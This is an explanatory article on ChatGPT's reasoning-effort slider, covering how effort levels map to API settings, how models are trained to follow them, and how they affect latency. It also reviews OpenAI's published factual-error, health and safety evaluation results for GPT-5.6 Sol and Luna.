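When a Plus subscriber sets the slider to High and asks about the two phone contracts, ChatGPT first has to pass the chosen level to the model. In OpenAI's API, a program does this with the reasoning.effort parameter. ChatGPT presumably does something equivalent, but OpenAI hasn't described this step.

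The model probably reads the setting as text, judging by OpenAI's advice about cost. The API can reuse computation from the start of a conversation as long as the start hasn't changed. OpenAI therefore tells developers who want to change the effort partway through a conversation with GPT-6 to leave the original setting alone and insert an update later. That advice makes sense if the original setting is part of the text at the start.

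The model then generates its reasoning tokens, from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every effort level. The phone contracts need only a few sums, so High may produce little more reasoning than Medium.

The model may use tools such as web search while reasoning. When it requests a search, other software runs it and adds the results to the text, and the model can reason about them before deciding what to do next. It may alternate between reasoning and searching several times for a single answer. OpenAI recommends the lowest API effort setting only for tasks that don't benefit from reasoning or from chains of tool calls.

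The model usually ends its own reasoning and writes the answer. Developers can also cap the total number of tokens, but the cap just cuts the model off. If the reasoning uses up the whole allowance, the developer pays for it and may get no visible answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. An effort setting is gentler because it influences when the model finishes.

Developers control the length of the visible reply with a parameter called verbosity, which is separate from reasoning effort. A model can therefore reason for thousands of tokens and then answer in one sentence.

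In the API, GPT-5.6 can by default reuse its reasoning from earlier turns, which older models did not do. OpenAI documents this only for the API, but if ChatGPT works the same way, a subscriber could ask a hard question at High, then switch to Instant for a follow-up and get a quick reply that builds on the earlier reasoning.

### The effort values behind the levels

OpenAI has not published how slider positions map to API effort values. The table lists the six effort values for GPT-5.6 Sol, summarizes OpenAI's advice to developers about them, and shows the slider positions with matching names.

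| API value | When OpenAI recommends it | Matching slider name |
|---|---|---|
| none | Speed is critical and reasoning doesn't help | No match |
| low | Speed matters, but some reasoning helps | No match |
| medium (default) | A balanced starting point | Medium |
| high | Tests show that more reasoning improves results | High |
| xhigh | Long tasks where tests show a clear benefit | Extra High |
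| max | The hardest tasks, where quality comes first | No match |

Judging by their names, Medium, High and Extra High probably correspond to medium, high and xhigh. But Chat has its own version of Sol, so even the same value might produce a different amount of reasoning there.

Instant is harder to match to an API setting. It could correspond to `none`, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol both accept, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra reject `none` in the API, even though GPT-6.2 answers at Instant in Chat. Either Instant now includes a little reasoning, or the Chat version of GPT-6.2 accepts a setting that the API versions don't.

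### Training a model to follow an effort level

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models that anyone can run on their own hardware. OpenAI trained both to support low, medium and high effort, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A developer chooses a level by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. Raising the level makes the same network reason for longer on average.

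The phrase works because OpenAI trained the models to connect each level with a length of reasoning. OpenAI doesn't explain how in the model card, but it used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3, an earlier ChatGPT model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The models in the card are the best public guide to how Sol's control might work, though OpenAI released Sol 11 months later and may have changed the method.

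Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, published a complete recipe. They started with a small reasoning model and 40,000 maths problems with known answers. To each problem they added an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, picking the number at random between 100 and 4,000. They then scored each attempt with this formula:

reward = correctness − α × |target length − actual length|

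Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so an attempt 500 tokens too short loses as much as one 500 tokens too long. The constant α is the penalty for each token above or below the target, and Aggarwal and Welleck used 0.0003. Here are the rewards for some attempts with a target of 1,000 tokens.

| Attempt | Correctness | Length penalty | Reward |
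|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Right answer, 1,500 tokens | 1 | 0.0003 × 500 = 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Right answer, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.0003 × 2,000 = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The 3,000-token attempt earns only 0.40 here, but it would earn the full 1.00 if the target were 3,000. A model that always wrote the same amount would therefore lose reward on most problems. To do well across the training set, the model has to use the number in the prompt. Correctness still usually matters more than length, because a right answer within 3,333 tokens of the target earns more than a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

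This formula encourages the model to pad its reasoning, because solving a problem in 500 tokens when the target is 3,000 earns a reward of only 0.25. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, that treats the target as a maximum. With a target of 3,000, a right answer earns 1.00 at 500 tokens, 0.50 at 3,000 and 0.35 at 3,500, while a wrong answer earns nothing. L1-Max can stop early on easy problems, which is closer to how OpenAI describes its own models.

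The first version came close to its target lengths on maths, with an average error of about 3%. On other subjects, which weren't part of this training, the error was 20–40%. The 3% figure slightly understates the typical miss, because the calculation compares the average length with the target, so attempts that are too long can cancel out ones that are too short.

In 2026, developers built similar controls into much larger models. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek puts an effort number from 1 to 100 in the prompt. During training, it penalises length heavily when the number is low and more lightly as the number rises. Each level offered to users corresponds to a particular number. Reflection, an American company, gave its Beam model an explicit effort input and trained it with a penalty that grows in proportion to length, according to the *Beam Model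 Technical Report* (2026).

DeepSeek's method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each token but sets no target length. To take an invented example, suppose another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 85%, adding 0.05 to the expected reward. If the penalty for those tokens totals 0.10, as it might at low effort, the model earns more by stopping, but if it totals 0.01, the model earns more by continuing. This kind of training can produce a model that works longer at high effort, but mainly on problems where the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

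The length penalty can also depend on a problem's difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a method that reduces the penalty on a right answer when the model rarely solves that problem. In the simplest version of the formula, the penalty is proportional to the model's success rate, so a problem it solves in 20% of attempts carries 20% of the full penalty. The model learns to use more tokens on hard problems without anyone moving a slider, which may be useful even for a model that has one.

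### Forcing the model to stop or continue

A developer can also control the length from outside, while the model is writing. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 1,000 worked examples and used a simple program to control how long it reasoned. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program replaces the model's own end marker with the word "Wait".

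In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to finish. The program added "Wait", and the model reread the question, counted again and got the correct answer, three.

This gives exact control over the maximum, but a cut-off can land in the middle of a calculation, and a model made to continue after it has finished may have nothing useful to add. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after about six forced continuations, and that blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

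They also tried telling the model how long to think. It stayed within a token limit given in the prompt in only two of five test runs, and they concluded that it couldn't reliably count tokens. When they limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps. Two months later, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to follow length instructions much more closely by rewarding it for reasoning at the right length, so the earlier poor result probably reflects how the model was trained more than a basic limit of models.

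A vaguer request to think for longer did sometimes work, so typing "think harder" in ChatGPT might lengthen the reasoning somewhat within the chosen level. This is only weak evidence about Sol, because the model tested was much older and smaller.

### Longer reasoning and parallel work

All these methods lengthen or shorten a single line of reasoning. A system can also use more computation by attempting the same question several times independently and combining the answers, most simply by majority vote. If four of five attempts choose the first phone contract, the system returns that answer.

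Five independent attempts of 600 tokens each use 3,000 tokens in total, the same as one 3,000-token line of reasoning, but they can run at the same time, so the user waits for only about 600 tokens. A single long line of reasoning can build on its earlier steps, while independent attempts can't build on each other, but it may not fit in the model's context window. When Muennighoff and colleagues asked their model for up to 512 steps, its response exceeded the window on 12 of 30 questions.

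OpenAI treats Pro as separate from effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes pro mode as applying "more model work" to a request before returning one final answer. Pro mode is available with any GPT-5.6 model and any of the six effort values, so a developer can run Sol in pro mode at medium effort. OpenAI charges for all the tokens from this work at the model's normal rate. It doesn't say whether the work consists of parallel attempts, one longer attempt or a mixture.

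Pro comes after Extra High on ChatGPT's slider, but the API documentation suggests that it is a different kind of setting from the effort levels. OpenAI tells developers there not to look for a separate Pro model, so GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which ChatGPT lists as a model, may be Sol running in pro mode. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this for ChatGPT.

Ultra, a mode in Codex, clearly works in parallel. In The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits*, Vaibhav Srivastav of OpenAI explained that Max, the other top setting, gives the model more time on a single problem, while Ultra sends several sub-agents to work on different parts of a task. In a majority vote, by contrast, every attempt tackles the whole question. Ultra suits work that can be split into independent parts, such as checking 12 suppliers' contracts for the same clause. It would help little with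 a proof in which each line depends on the one before.

Chat's slider has no Ultra position, but a subscriber who chooses Pro may now get something similar, because GPT-6 Pro can also run several agents in parallel.

### Why a label does not fix an amount of thought

An effort level is an instruction, but the model also adjusts the length of its reasoning to the question. On the questions about social bias in *BiasTrace* (2026), gpt-oss-120b averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low was zero, so at least half of its responses contained no reasoning. In OpenAI's tests on hard competition maths, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem. Those tests used high effort, so the comparison isn't exact, but the effort setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

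Effort labels also mean different things at different companies. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tested models on data analysis for businesses, included several models that accept more labels than they have levels. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, so switching between the two has no effect, and GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high. OpenAI's GPT-6 models did have separate levels in these tests.

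In September 2025, TechBriefly's *OpenAI rolls out toggle for GPT-5 Thinking effort levels* (2025) reported that each setting on ChatGPT's earlier toggle had an internal number, known as its "juice" value. Windows Report's *You can now choose how hard GPT-5 can "think" in ChatGPT* listed all four values, citing the technology site Bleeping Computer.

| Setting in September 2025 | Internal value | Name since June 2026 |
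|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | Dropped |
| Standard | 18 | Medium |
| Extended | 64 | High |
| Heavy | 200 | Extra High |

Neither report says what the numbers measure, so although Extended's number was three and a half times Standard's, Extended may not have reasoned three and a half times as long. The numbers might be inputs to the model, like DeepSeek's effort numbers, with no simple relation to tokens or seconds. They also applied to GPT-5 Thinking, so we can't use them to work out what High means for GPT-6.2. But each name seems to have stood for a number that OpenAI could change.

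OpenAI later changed how much thinking each setting produced. On 10 January 2026, it reduced thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking at Standard and Light because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. The update also accidentally reduced Extended. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended to its earlier level on 4 February, according to its release notes.

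For 25 days, subscribers who selected Extended got less thinking than before, though the label hadn't changed. OpenAI didn't say how large the cut was or how it happened. Subscribers who thought in late January that ChatGPT had become careless may have been right, although the release notes don't show how much the cut affected answers. The reductions to Standard were deliberate, and OpenAI didn't reverse them in February.

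In the same note, OpenAI warned that thinking time is "not directly comparable across different models", because it tunes each one separately. Srivastav similarly said that GPT-5.6's levels don't correspond to GPT-5.5's, and that people switching from GPT-5.5 should start one level lower. OpenAI's developer guide instead recommends testing both the old setting and the one below it.

The warning also applies to automatic upgrades in ChatGPT. A subscriber who stayed on High when GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in October may have got more or less reasoning than before on the same question.

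## How much longer does an answer take at a higher setting?

In early August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 16 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer at medium effort, 21 seconds at high and 56 at xhigh. *OpenAI*, a results page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists these times for OpenAI's API. OpenAI doesn't publish waiting times for the slider's positions, and nobody seems to have published a test that times the same prompts at each position, so the API figures are the best available guide for subscribers.

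### The parts of the wait

The time until an answer is complete is roughly this sum:

total time = startup + (reasoning tokens ÷ speed) + tool time + (answer tokens ÷ speed)

Startup covers sending the request, any queue at the data centre, and the model's reading of the conversation so far. Speed is the number of tokens the model generates per second. It appears twice in the sum because the model writes its reasoning and its answer in the same way. Tool time is the wait for searches and other software. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* estimates the time per task with a shorter version of this sum, dividing reasoning and answer tokens by speed.

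Raising the level mainly increases the second part. It may also increase tool time, since a model that works longer on a question has more chances to search.

Artificial Analysis' August results don't list reasoning tokens, but we can estimate them from the wait before the answer. Until November, the company estimated that wait from average reasoning tokens and speed, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The answer began after 48.05 seconds at xhigh and after 1.03 seconds with reasoning turned off. If startup takes the same time in both cases, the 47-second difference is reasoning time, which at 63 tokens per second comes to about 2,960 tokens.

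| Part of the wait | Medium effort | Xhigh effort |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Reasoning | 370 tokens ÷ 59 per second = 6.2 s | 2,960 tokens ÷ 63 per second = 47.0 s |
| Tools | None | None |
| Visible answer | 500 tokens ÷ 59 per second = 8.5 s | 500 tokens ÷ 63 per second = 7.9 s |
| Total | About 16 s | About 56 s |

The model did eight times as much reasoning at xhigh as at medium, but the whole answer took only three and a half times as long. The ratio would be smaller for a longer answer. A 2,000-token answer takes more than half a minute to write at either level, so the total would be about 41 seconds at medium and 80 at xhigh.

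Searches have a similar effect. Suppose the question needs three searches of five seconds each (invented figures). Both totals rise by 15 seconds, to about 31 seconds at medium and 71 at xhigh. But if the model runs six searches at xhigh and three at medium, the xhigh total is about 86 seconds.

### Measurements at each effort level

The table shows the average wait, in seconds, for GPT-5.6 Sol at all six API values. Reasoning tokens are calculated as in the example above. The last column comes from Artificial Analysis in late November.

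| API effort | Slider position with a matching name | Reasoning tokens, August | Answer begins, August | 500-token answer complete, August | Answer begins, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | None (perhaps Instant) | 0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| low | None | 150 | 3.4 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| medium | Medium | 370 | 7.2 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| high | High | 740 | 13.0 | 21.1 | 8.5 |
| xhigh | Extra High | 3,000 | 48.1 | 56.0 | 18.7 |
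| max | None | 8,900 | 137.8 | 145.4 | 46.0 |

In August, going from medium to high added about five seconds, while going from high to xhigh added 35. If the slider behaves the same way, Plus subscribers avoid the larger increase because their plan stops at High, and choosing High over Medium adds little time to an ordinary question.

The drop between August and November doesn't mean that Sol started thinking much less, because Artificial Analysis changed both its timing method and its tests on 3 November. It now times each request directly instead of estimating the wait. The newer figures average the waits for single requests of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens and for agentic tasks that run over many turns. For the agentic tasks, it averages the wait over all the turns, many of which probably need little thought. Generation had also become faster, rising from 59 to 65 tokens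 per second in August to 104 to 122 in November.

The two sets of results are most similar at the lower levels. In both, the answer took 1.8 times as long to begin at high as at medium. The results differ more at the next step up, where xhigh took 3.7 times as long as high in August but 2.2 times as long in November.

Neither set covers the Pro position, and the xhigh and max figures can't stand in for it.

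The relevant model for Free and Go users is Luna, which generated more than twice as many tokens per second as Sol in August. Luna completed a 500-token answer in 3.9 seconds without reasoning, 6.3 at medium effort and 14.7 at high. OpenAI doesn't say which effort level the Think button uses, so these figures give only a range. They suggest that a free user who selects Think may wait less than a Plus subscriber who selects High.

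### Harder tasks

Difficult work takes far more tokens than you would expect from the August table. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported that Sol at max used about 15,000 output tokens per task on the company's main set of tests, which includes coding, science and multi-step office work. At the August speed of 65 tokens per second, that would take nearly four minutes, not counting time spent using tools.

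*Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* (Dubach, 2026) estimates from Artificial Analysis data that Sol would need about 88 hours to complete the full set of tests at high, 150 at xhigh and 270 at max.

Max therefore took about three times as long as high on these tests, whereas the August waits imply twelve times as many reasoning tokens. This is probably because hard tasks require a lot of reasoning even at high, while on easier prompts the model can stop early at high but keeps reasoning at max. The tests also include long answers and code, which the model has to write at any level. If this explanation is right, raising the level causes the largest proportional increase in waiting time on easy questions, which least need the extra reasoning.

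### From the API to ChatGPT

These timings may not match what a subscriber sees. Artificial Analysis tests a version of Sol that it lists as released on 9 July, while Chat uses the August version. Artificial Analysis also sends its requests from a Google data centre in the central United States and excludes the time tools take to run. In ChatGPT, the model may also have to read saved memories, custom instructions and a long conversation. OpenAI may also serve ChatGPT at a different speed from the API.

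The available timings from ChatGPT itself come from user complaints. In *GPT-5.6 High execution regression*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a Plus subscriber posted durations from their own conversation records for the High setting, which the records still called Extended. One answer took 102 minutes and 26 seconds. Three answers in a different conversation took about 39, 43 and 85 minutes, while a shorter request later in August took around four minutes.

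These are extreme cases. One of the subscriber's requests required ChatGPT to consult 1,200 web pages, and most people will never ask for anything like it. Even so, High has no typical duration. It can take 13 seconds on one request and more than an hour on another.

The thread also suggests that ordinary Chat may have had a time limit. From 20 August, the subscriber's longest turns kept ending after about 26 minutes, with six recorded at between 25 minutes 41 seconds and 26 minutes 4 seconds. In the test with 1,200 pages, ChatGPT stopped after 26 minutes 43 seconds with 31 entries complete. It had offered to continue the task in Work, but the subscriber declined in order to keep testing Chat.

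A Pro subscriber independently reported a similar duration in *August 26 Update*, a post on the same forum. ChatGPT worked for 25 minutes and 54 seconds on a 20,000-word story, then returned a report about the story but not the story. A cut-off would explain such closely matching times better than the difficulty of the tasks alone, but the posts don't establish that there was one or show whether it still applies. For a task of this size, accepting the offer of Work would be better than staying in Chat.

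The Pro subscriber also described a High request that finished in about 18 seconds, with an answer that included a false statement that an uploaded file was missing. According to the post, OpenAI acknowledged that a fault had sent about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini, and said it had fixed the problem. Some fast response times measured that week could therefore be due to the smaller model rather than the effort setting.

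### Why one setting takes different times

Response time varies mostly with the question, because the model reasons longer on harder questions and sometimes needs to search. The same question can also take longer on one day than on another.

The hardware that runs a model handles many people's requests together. *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft technical standard, explains that the time for each request depends on how many others are running, how long the input is, and whether the system can reuse earlier computation. A follow-up in a long conversation may start quickly if that computation is still stored and slowly if it isn't.

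How a model is served can greatly change how long the same amount of reasoning takes. Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to several providers, listed median speeds of 40, 74 and 113 tokens per second on its page for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those speeds, 3,000 reasoning tokens take 75, 41 and 27 seconds.

Two results for Sol at max show the same effect. In early August, the answer began after about 138 seconds, at 65 tokens per second, which implies about 8,900 tokens of reasoning. Artificial Analysis listed 92 seconds and 102 tokens per second at another date, using the older method, which implies about 9,200. The wait was a third shorter in the second result, although the model did slightly more reasoning.

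Even average waits can change a lot within weeks. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (High) vs. Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)* listed a wait of 16.0 seconds before Sol began answering at high. By late November, the wait was 8.5 seconds. Both figures date from after the change of method. Sol's speed rose from 89 to 113 tokens per second, but that alone would have cut the wait only to about 13 seconds. Artificial Analysis draws new tasks for each run, so easier tasks may explain some of the remaining drop. A subscriber who times two or three questions at each level has far less data and could easily mistake the effect of a busy hour for that of the slider.

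Changing the model can matter as much as changing the level. In the August results for the high setting, GPT-5.5 took 36 seconds to begin its answer and Sol took 13. Willison (2026) found in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* that GPT-6 Astra used significantly fewer tokens than Sol at each effort level on the same drawing task. OpenAI can also change how much an existing model thinks, as it did in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses.

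Users can buy speed separately from effort, though not in Chat. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras and refers to an "order-of-magnitude change in speed". At ten times the August speed, the 47 seconds of reasoning at xhigh would take less than five seconds. OpenAI has since offered Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex, on the $500 Pro plan.

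### Answers that begin before the thinking ends

Until October 2026, a user who asked a hard question in Chat normally had to wait for the reasoning and searches to finish before the answer began. Since 7 October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it continues to think or use tools. It then adds findings without another prompt, according to OpenAI.

This lets the user start reading sooner, but the full answer may not finish any sooner. For example, a hypothetical question might need 1 second of startup, 30 seconds of reasoning, 10 seconds of searching and 8 seconds of writing. In the old order, the answer begins after 41 seconds and ends after 49. If GPT-6 writes a first part after 10 seconds of reasoning, the user starts reading after 11 seconds. The answer still ends after about 49 seconds because the model has to generate the same number of tokens.

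The model can save some time by writing while a search is running. If all 8 seconds of writing in this example overlapped with the search, the answer would end after 41 seconds. But a model that returns to an answer several times may write more text in total. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 in ChatGPT as giving faster answers, which could mean that they start sooner, finish sooner or both.

The feature makes waiting times harder to compare. "Time to first answer token" used to include nearly all of the thinking, but when an answer begins early, it includes only the thinking before the first part. To compare GPT-6 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or one level with another, a user would have to measure the time until the answer is complete.

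Readers may also need to read past an early answer. If GPT-6 began comparing the two phone contracts with a first impression and corrected it later, someone who stopped reading after two sentences could choose the more expensive one. OpenAI describes the later text as adding detail and does not mention corrections, but further reasoning can change a conclusion.

ChatGPT can begin answering early at settings from Instant to Extra High, but not at Pro, where the wait may be longest. The feature works on the web and in up-to-date mobile apps, but not in the older desktop apps for macOS and Windows. OpenAI announced faster responses from GPT-6 Pro on 16 October, but the release note included no response times.

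## What did OpenAI measure about the model behind the slider?

In launch tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. OpenAI did not publish Sol's results at each slider position, so the tests don't show whether moving the slider up reduces errors further.

OpenAI published the results in the launch announcement and the August system card. According to the card, OpenAI ran all safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting the models use in deployment, "like in instant", to reflect "the vast majority of usage". It ran capability tests at maximum effort to find out the most the models could do.

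This rule suits a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, because most ordinary conversations happen at the lowest setting, and someone seeking help with a cyberattack would presumably choose the highest. The rule is less useful to a subscriber choosing between Medium and High, because it covers neither.

| What OpenAI tested | Reasoning setting |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content and mental health conversations | Lowest |
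| Biology and cybersecurity skills | Maximum |
| Factual errors | Not stated |
| Health answers | Not stated |

The remark about the vast majority of usage is also a rare hint about how people use ChatGPT. But that usage includes free users, who don't have the slider, so it doesn't show how often subscribers leave theirs at Instant.

### Factual errors

OpenAI tested the models on financial, medical and legal prompts and reported that responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. These reductions are relative, so if GPT-5.5 Instant had made an error in 25 of every 100 responses (an invented figure), Sol would have done so in 8 and Luna in 9 or 10.

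In the system card, OpenAI reports results for three sets of prompts. The first represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second contains conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts where a correct answer matters most, and it seems to be the source of the launch figures.

| Prompt set | Reduction in errors, Sol | Reduction in errors, Luna |
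|---|---|---|
| Fact-heavy conversations | About 60% | About 30% |
| Conversations flagged by users | About 60% | About 30% |
| High-stakes prompts | About 60% | Over 60% |

The figure OpenAI gave for Luna at launch therefore came from the set on which Luna did best. For a free user with an everyday factual question, 30% is the better guide. Sol improved by a similar amount on all three sets. OpenAI doesn't explain why Sol's reduction is "roughly 60%" in the card and 68% in the announcement. It may have rounded loosely, or the card's figure may combine different measures.

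OpenAI chose all three sets to be difficult and warns that the error rates don't reflect normal use. The flagged conversations are also a biased sample, since they were chosen because an older model failed on them. If some of those failures were GPT-5.5 Instant's, the set would make that model look worse than it was. But Sol did about as well on the other two sets, so this bias can't explain much of its improvement.

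A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in the responses. OpenAI then calculated the share of individual claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. Two models can match on the first measure and differ widely on the second. Suppose each model answers ten questions with 20 claims per answer and gets ten claims wrong, an error rate of 5% per claim. If one model made all ten errors in a single answer, 10% of its responses would contain an error, compared with 100% if the other made one error in every answer.

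The rate per response also depends on length, since a shorter answer has fewer claims that could be wrong. Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's on OpenAI's main health test. If each claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, cutting answers from 20 claims to 16 would lower the share with an error from 33% to 28%, a reduction of about a sixth. Shorter answers might therefore explain some of the 68%, but far from all of it.

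The grading model can also make mistakes. If it missed the same proportion of errors from both models, the relative reduction per claim would stay the same. It would be a bigger problem if the grader were more lenient towards one model's style, for example by overlooking errors in short, confident prose. OpenAI does not report in the card how often the grades agreed with those of human experts.

The 68% figure compares Sol with a fast model, but subscribers could already choose GPT-5.5 Thinking for hard questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compared the earlier version of Sol with GPT-5.5 Thinking on conversations flagged by users, and found that Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors. OpenAI worked on factual reliability again before August, so the two comparisons aren't equivalent, but people who routinely chose Thinking probably still gained much less than 68%.

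None of these figures isolates the effect of the slider. In the invented example, Sol made errors in 8 of 100 responses. If those responses were generated at Instant, the number with errors at High could be 4 or still 8, and either would be consistent with everything OpenAI published at launch. Measuring the slider's effect would require giving the same prompts to the same version of Sol at every position.

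### Health answers

OpenAI also tested the models on HealthBench, which grades answers in realistic health conversations against criteria written by physicians. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness and whether an answer directs people to care when they need it. HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. The table gives length-adjusted scores out of 100, with unadjusted scores in brackets.

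| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 (50.9) | 55.0 (52.1) | 53.3 (50.7) |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 (21.3) | 31.4 (27.1) | 28.7 (24.9) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 (94.6) | 95.5 (95.3) | 94.8 (94.6) |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 (40.7) | 54.0 (56.6) | 44.1 (46.8) |

A long answer can meet more of the criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI lowers the scores of long answers and raises those of short ones. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On the main HealthBench test, the adjustment is 2.99 points for every 500 characters above or below that:

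adjusted score = unadjusted score + 2.99 × (2,000 − length) ÷ 500

Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, 486 fewer than 2,000. The adjustment adds 2.99 × 486 ÷ 500, or 2.9 points, raising Sol's score from 52.1 to 55.0.

GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers, averaging 1,922 characters, and gained only 0.5 points from the adjustment. Sol's lead was 1.2 points before the adjustment and 3.6 after it, so two-thirds of the reported gain came from shorter answers. Luna was slightly behind GPT-5.5 Instant before the adjustment and ahead after it. OpenAI's statement that Luna improved on every health test is true only of the adjusted scores.

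Shorter answers account for more of the improvement on this test than better medical content does, though they do help someone who wants to know whether a rash needs a doctor. On HealthBench Professional, however, Sol gained about 16 points with or without the adjustment, and its answers became slightly longer. This is the strongest health result in the card. In July, OpenAI had already recommended the Professional test for measuring further progress because it believed the main test was approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models.

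The adjustment counts only the length of the final answer, not the reasoning tokens. If High produced a better answer of the same length, the adjustment would not reduce its gain.

The health comparison probably uses the original version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The model's health scores in August are identical to those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May. OpenAI updated the model later in May and again in June, and listed both updates separately in the August safety results. If the health comparison does use the original version, users may have had some of the improvement before Sol arrived.

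### Were these scores measured at Instant?

They probably were, although OpenAI doesn't say so. Its rule about settings covers safety and capability tests, and the card treats health and factual errors separately from both.

The August scores may come from a lower reasoning setting than the July scores. OpenAI ran the baseline, GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT at a low reasoning effort, so the natural comparison is with Sol at its own lowest setting. Scores on HealthBench Professional also fell between July and August, from 60.5 to 54.0 for Sol and from 55.7 to 44.1 for Luna. OpenAI considered the two versions of Sol similar in capability, so a lower setting in August would help explain the drop.

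Sol's 6.5-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of extra reasoning, because OpenAI had also retrained the August version for everyday conversation and the July scores have no stated effort level. On the main HealthBench test, the two versions were only 2 points apart.

### Safety results

For disallowed content, OpenAI used difficult examples based on real ChatGPT conversations and measured the share of responses that didn't break its policies. It tested the models without the additional safeguards ChatGPT normally has. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with simulated users.

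| Category (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

Sol was comparable to GPT-5.5 Instant in most categories of disallowed content but did worse on gore and sexual content. OpenAI also lists gore as an exception to Luna's comparable results, though Luna's score went up. ChatGPT has a further safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. OpenAI also restricts gore and sexual content more tightly for users it believes are under 18.

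"Comparable" means that OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't show that the models are equally safe. For instance, Sol's extremism score fell by 0.037, and a larger test might show whether that was chance. Improvements may also be due to chance. In new tests for users under 18, the score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 with the June model to 0.808 with Sol, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences in those tests.

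The most serious result concerns self-harm. In this test, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its replies, and OpenAI checks every reply instead of only the last. The share of replies that broke its policies rose from 3.3% with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% with Sol, a statistically significant increase. Sol still did better than the May version, which had a rate of 14.8%, but it lost a little more than half of the improvement OpenAI had made in June.

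OpenAI did not see an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried Sol with real users. This result may differ from the simulated one because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, and real ones like them may be too rare for a short trial to detect a change. ChatGPT's other safeguards may also have caught some bad replies. But OpenAI gives no figures for the trial, and even a rare failure can matter a great deal to the person in that conversation. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy, as it had said in May about GPT-5.5 Instant.

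OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, so these scores can be compared fairly only within one system card. The original GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, scored 0.913 on simulated self-harm conversations in the May card but 0.839 in the August one. Sol's 0.901 looks slightly worse than the first score but clearly better than the second.

### What is missing between the lowest and highest settings

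OpenAI measured Sol's safety at or near Instant and its capabilities at maximum effort, which may be higher than any ordinary position on the slider. At maximum effort, Sol solved 97% of a set of hacking challenges. OpenAI treats both Sol and Luna as having high capability in cybersecurity and biology. The safety and capability results may not apply to a subscriber using Medium.

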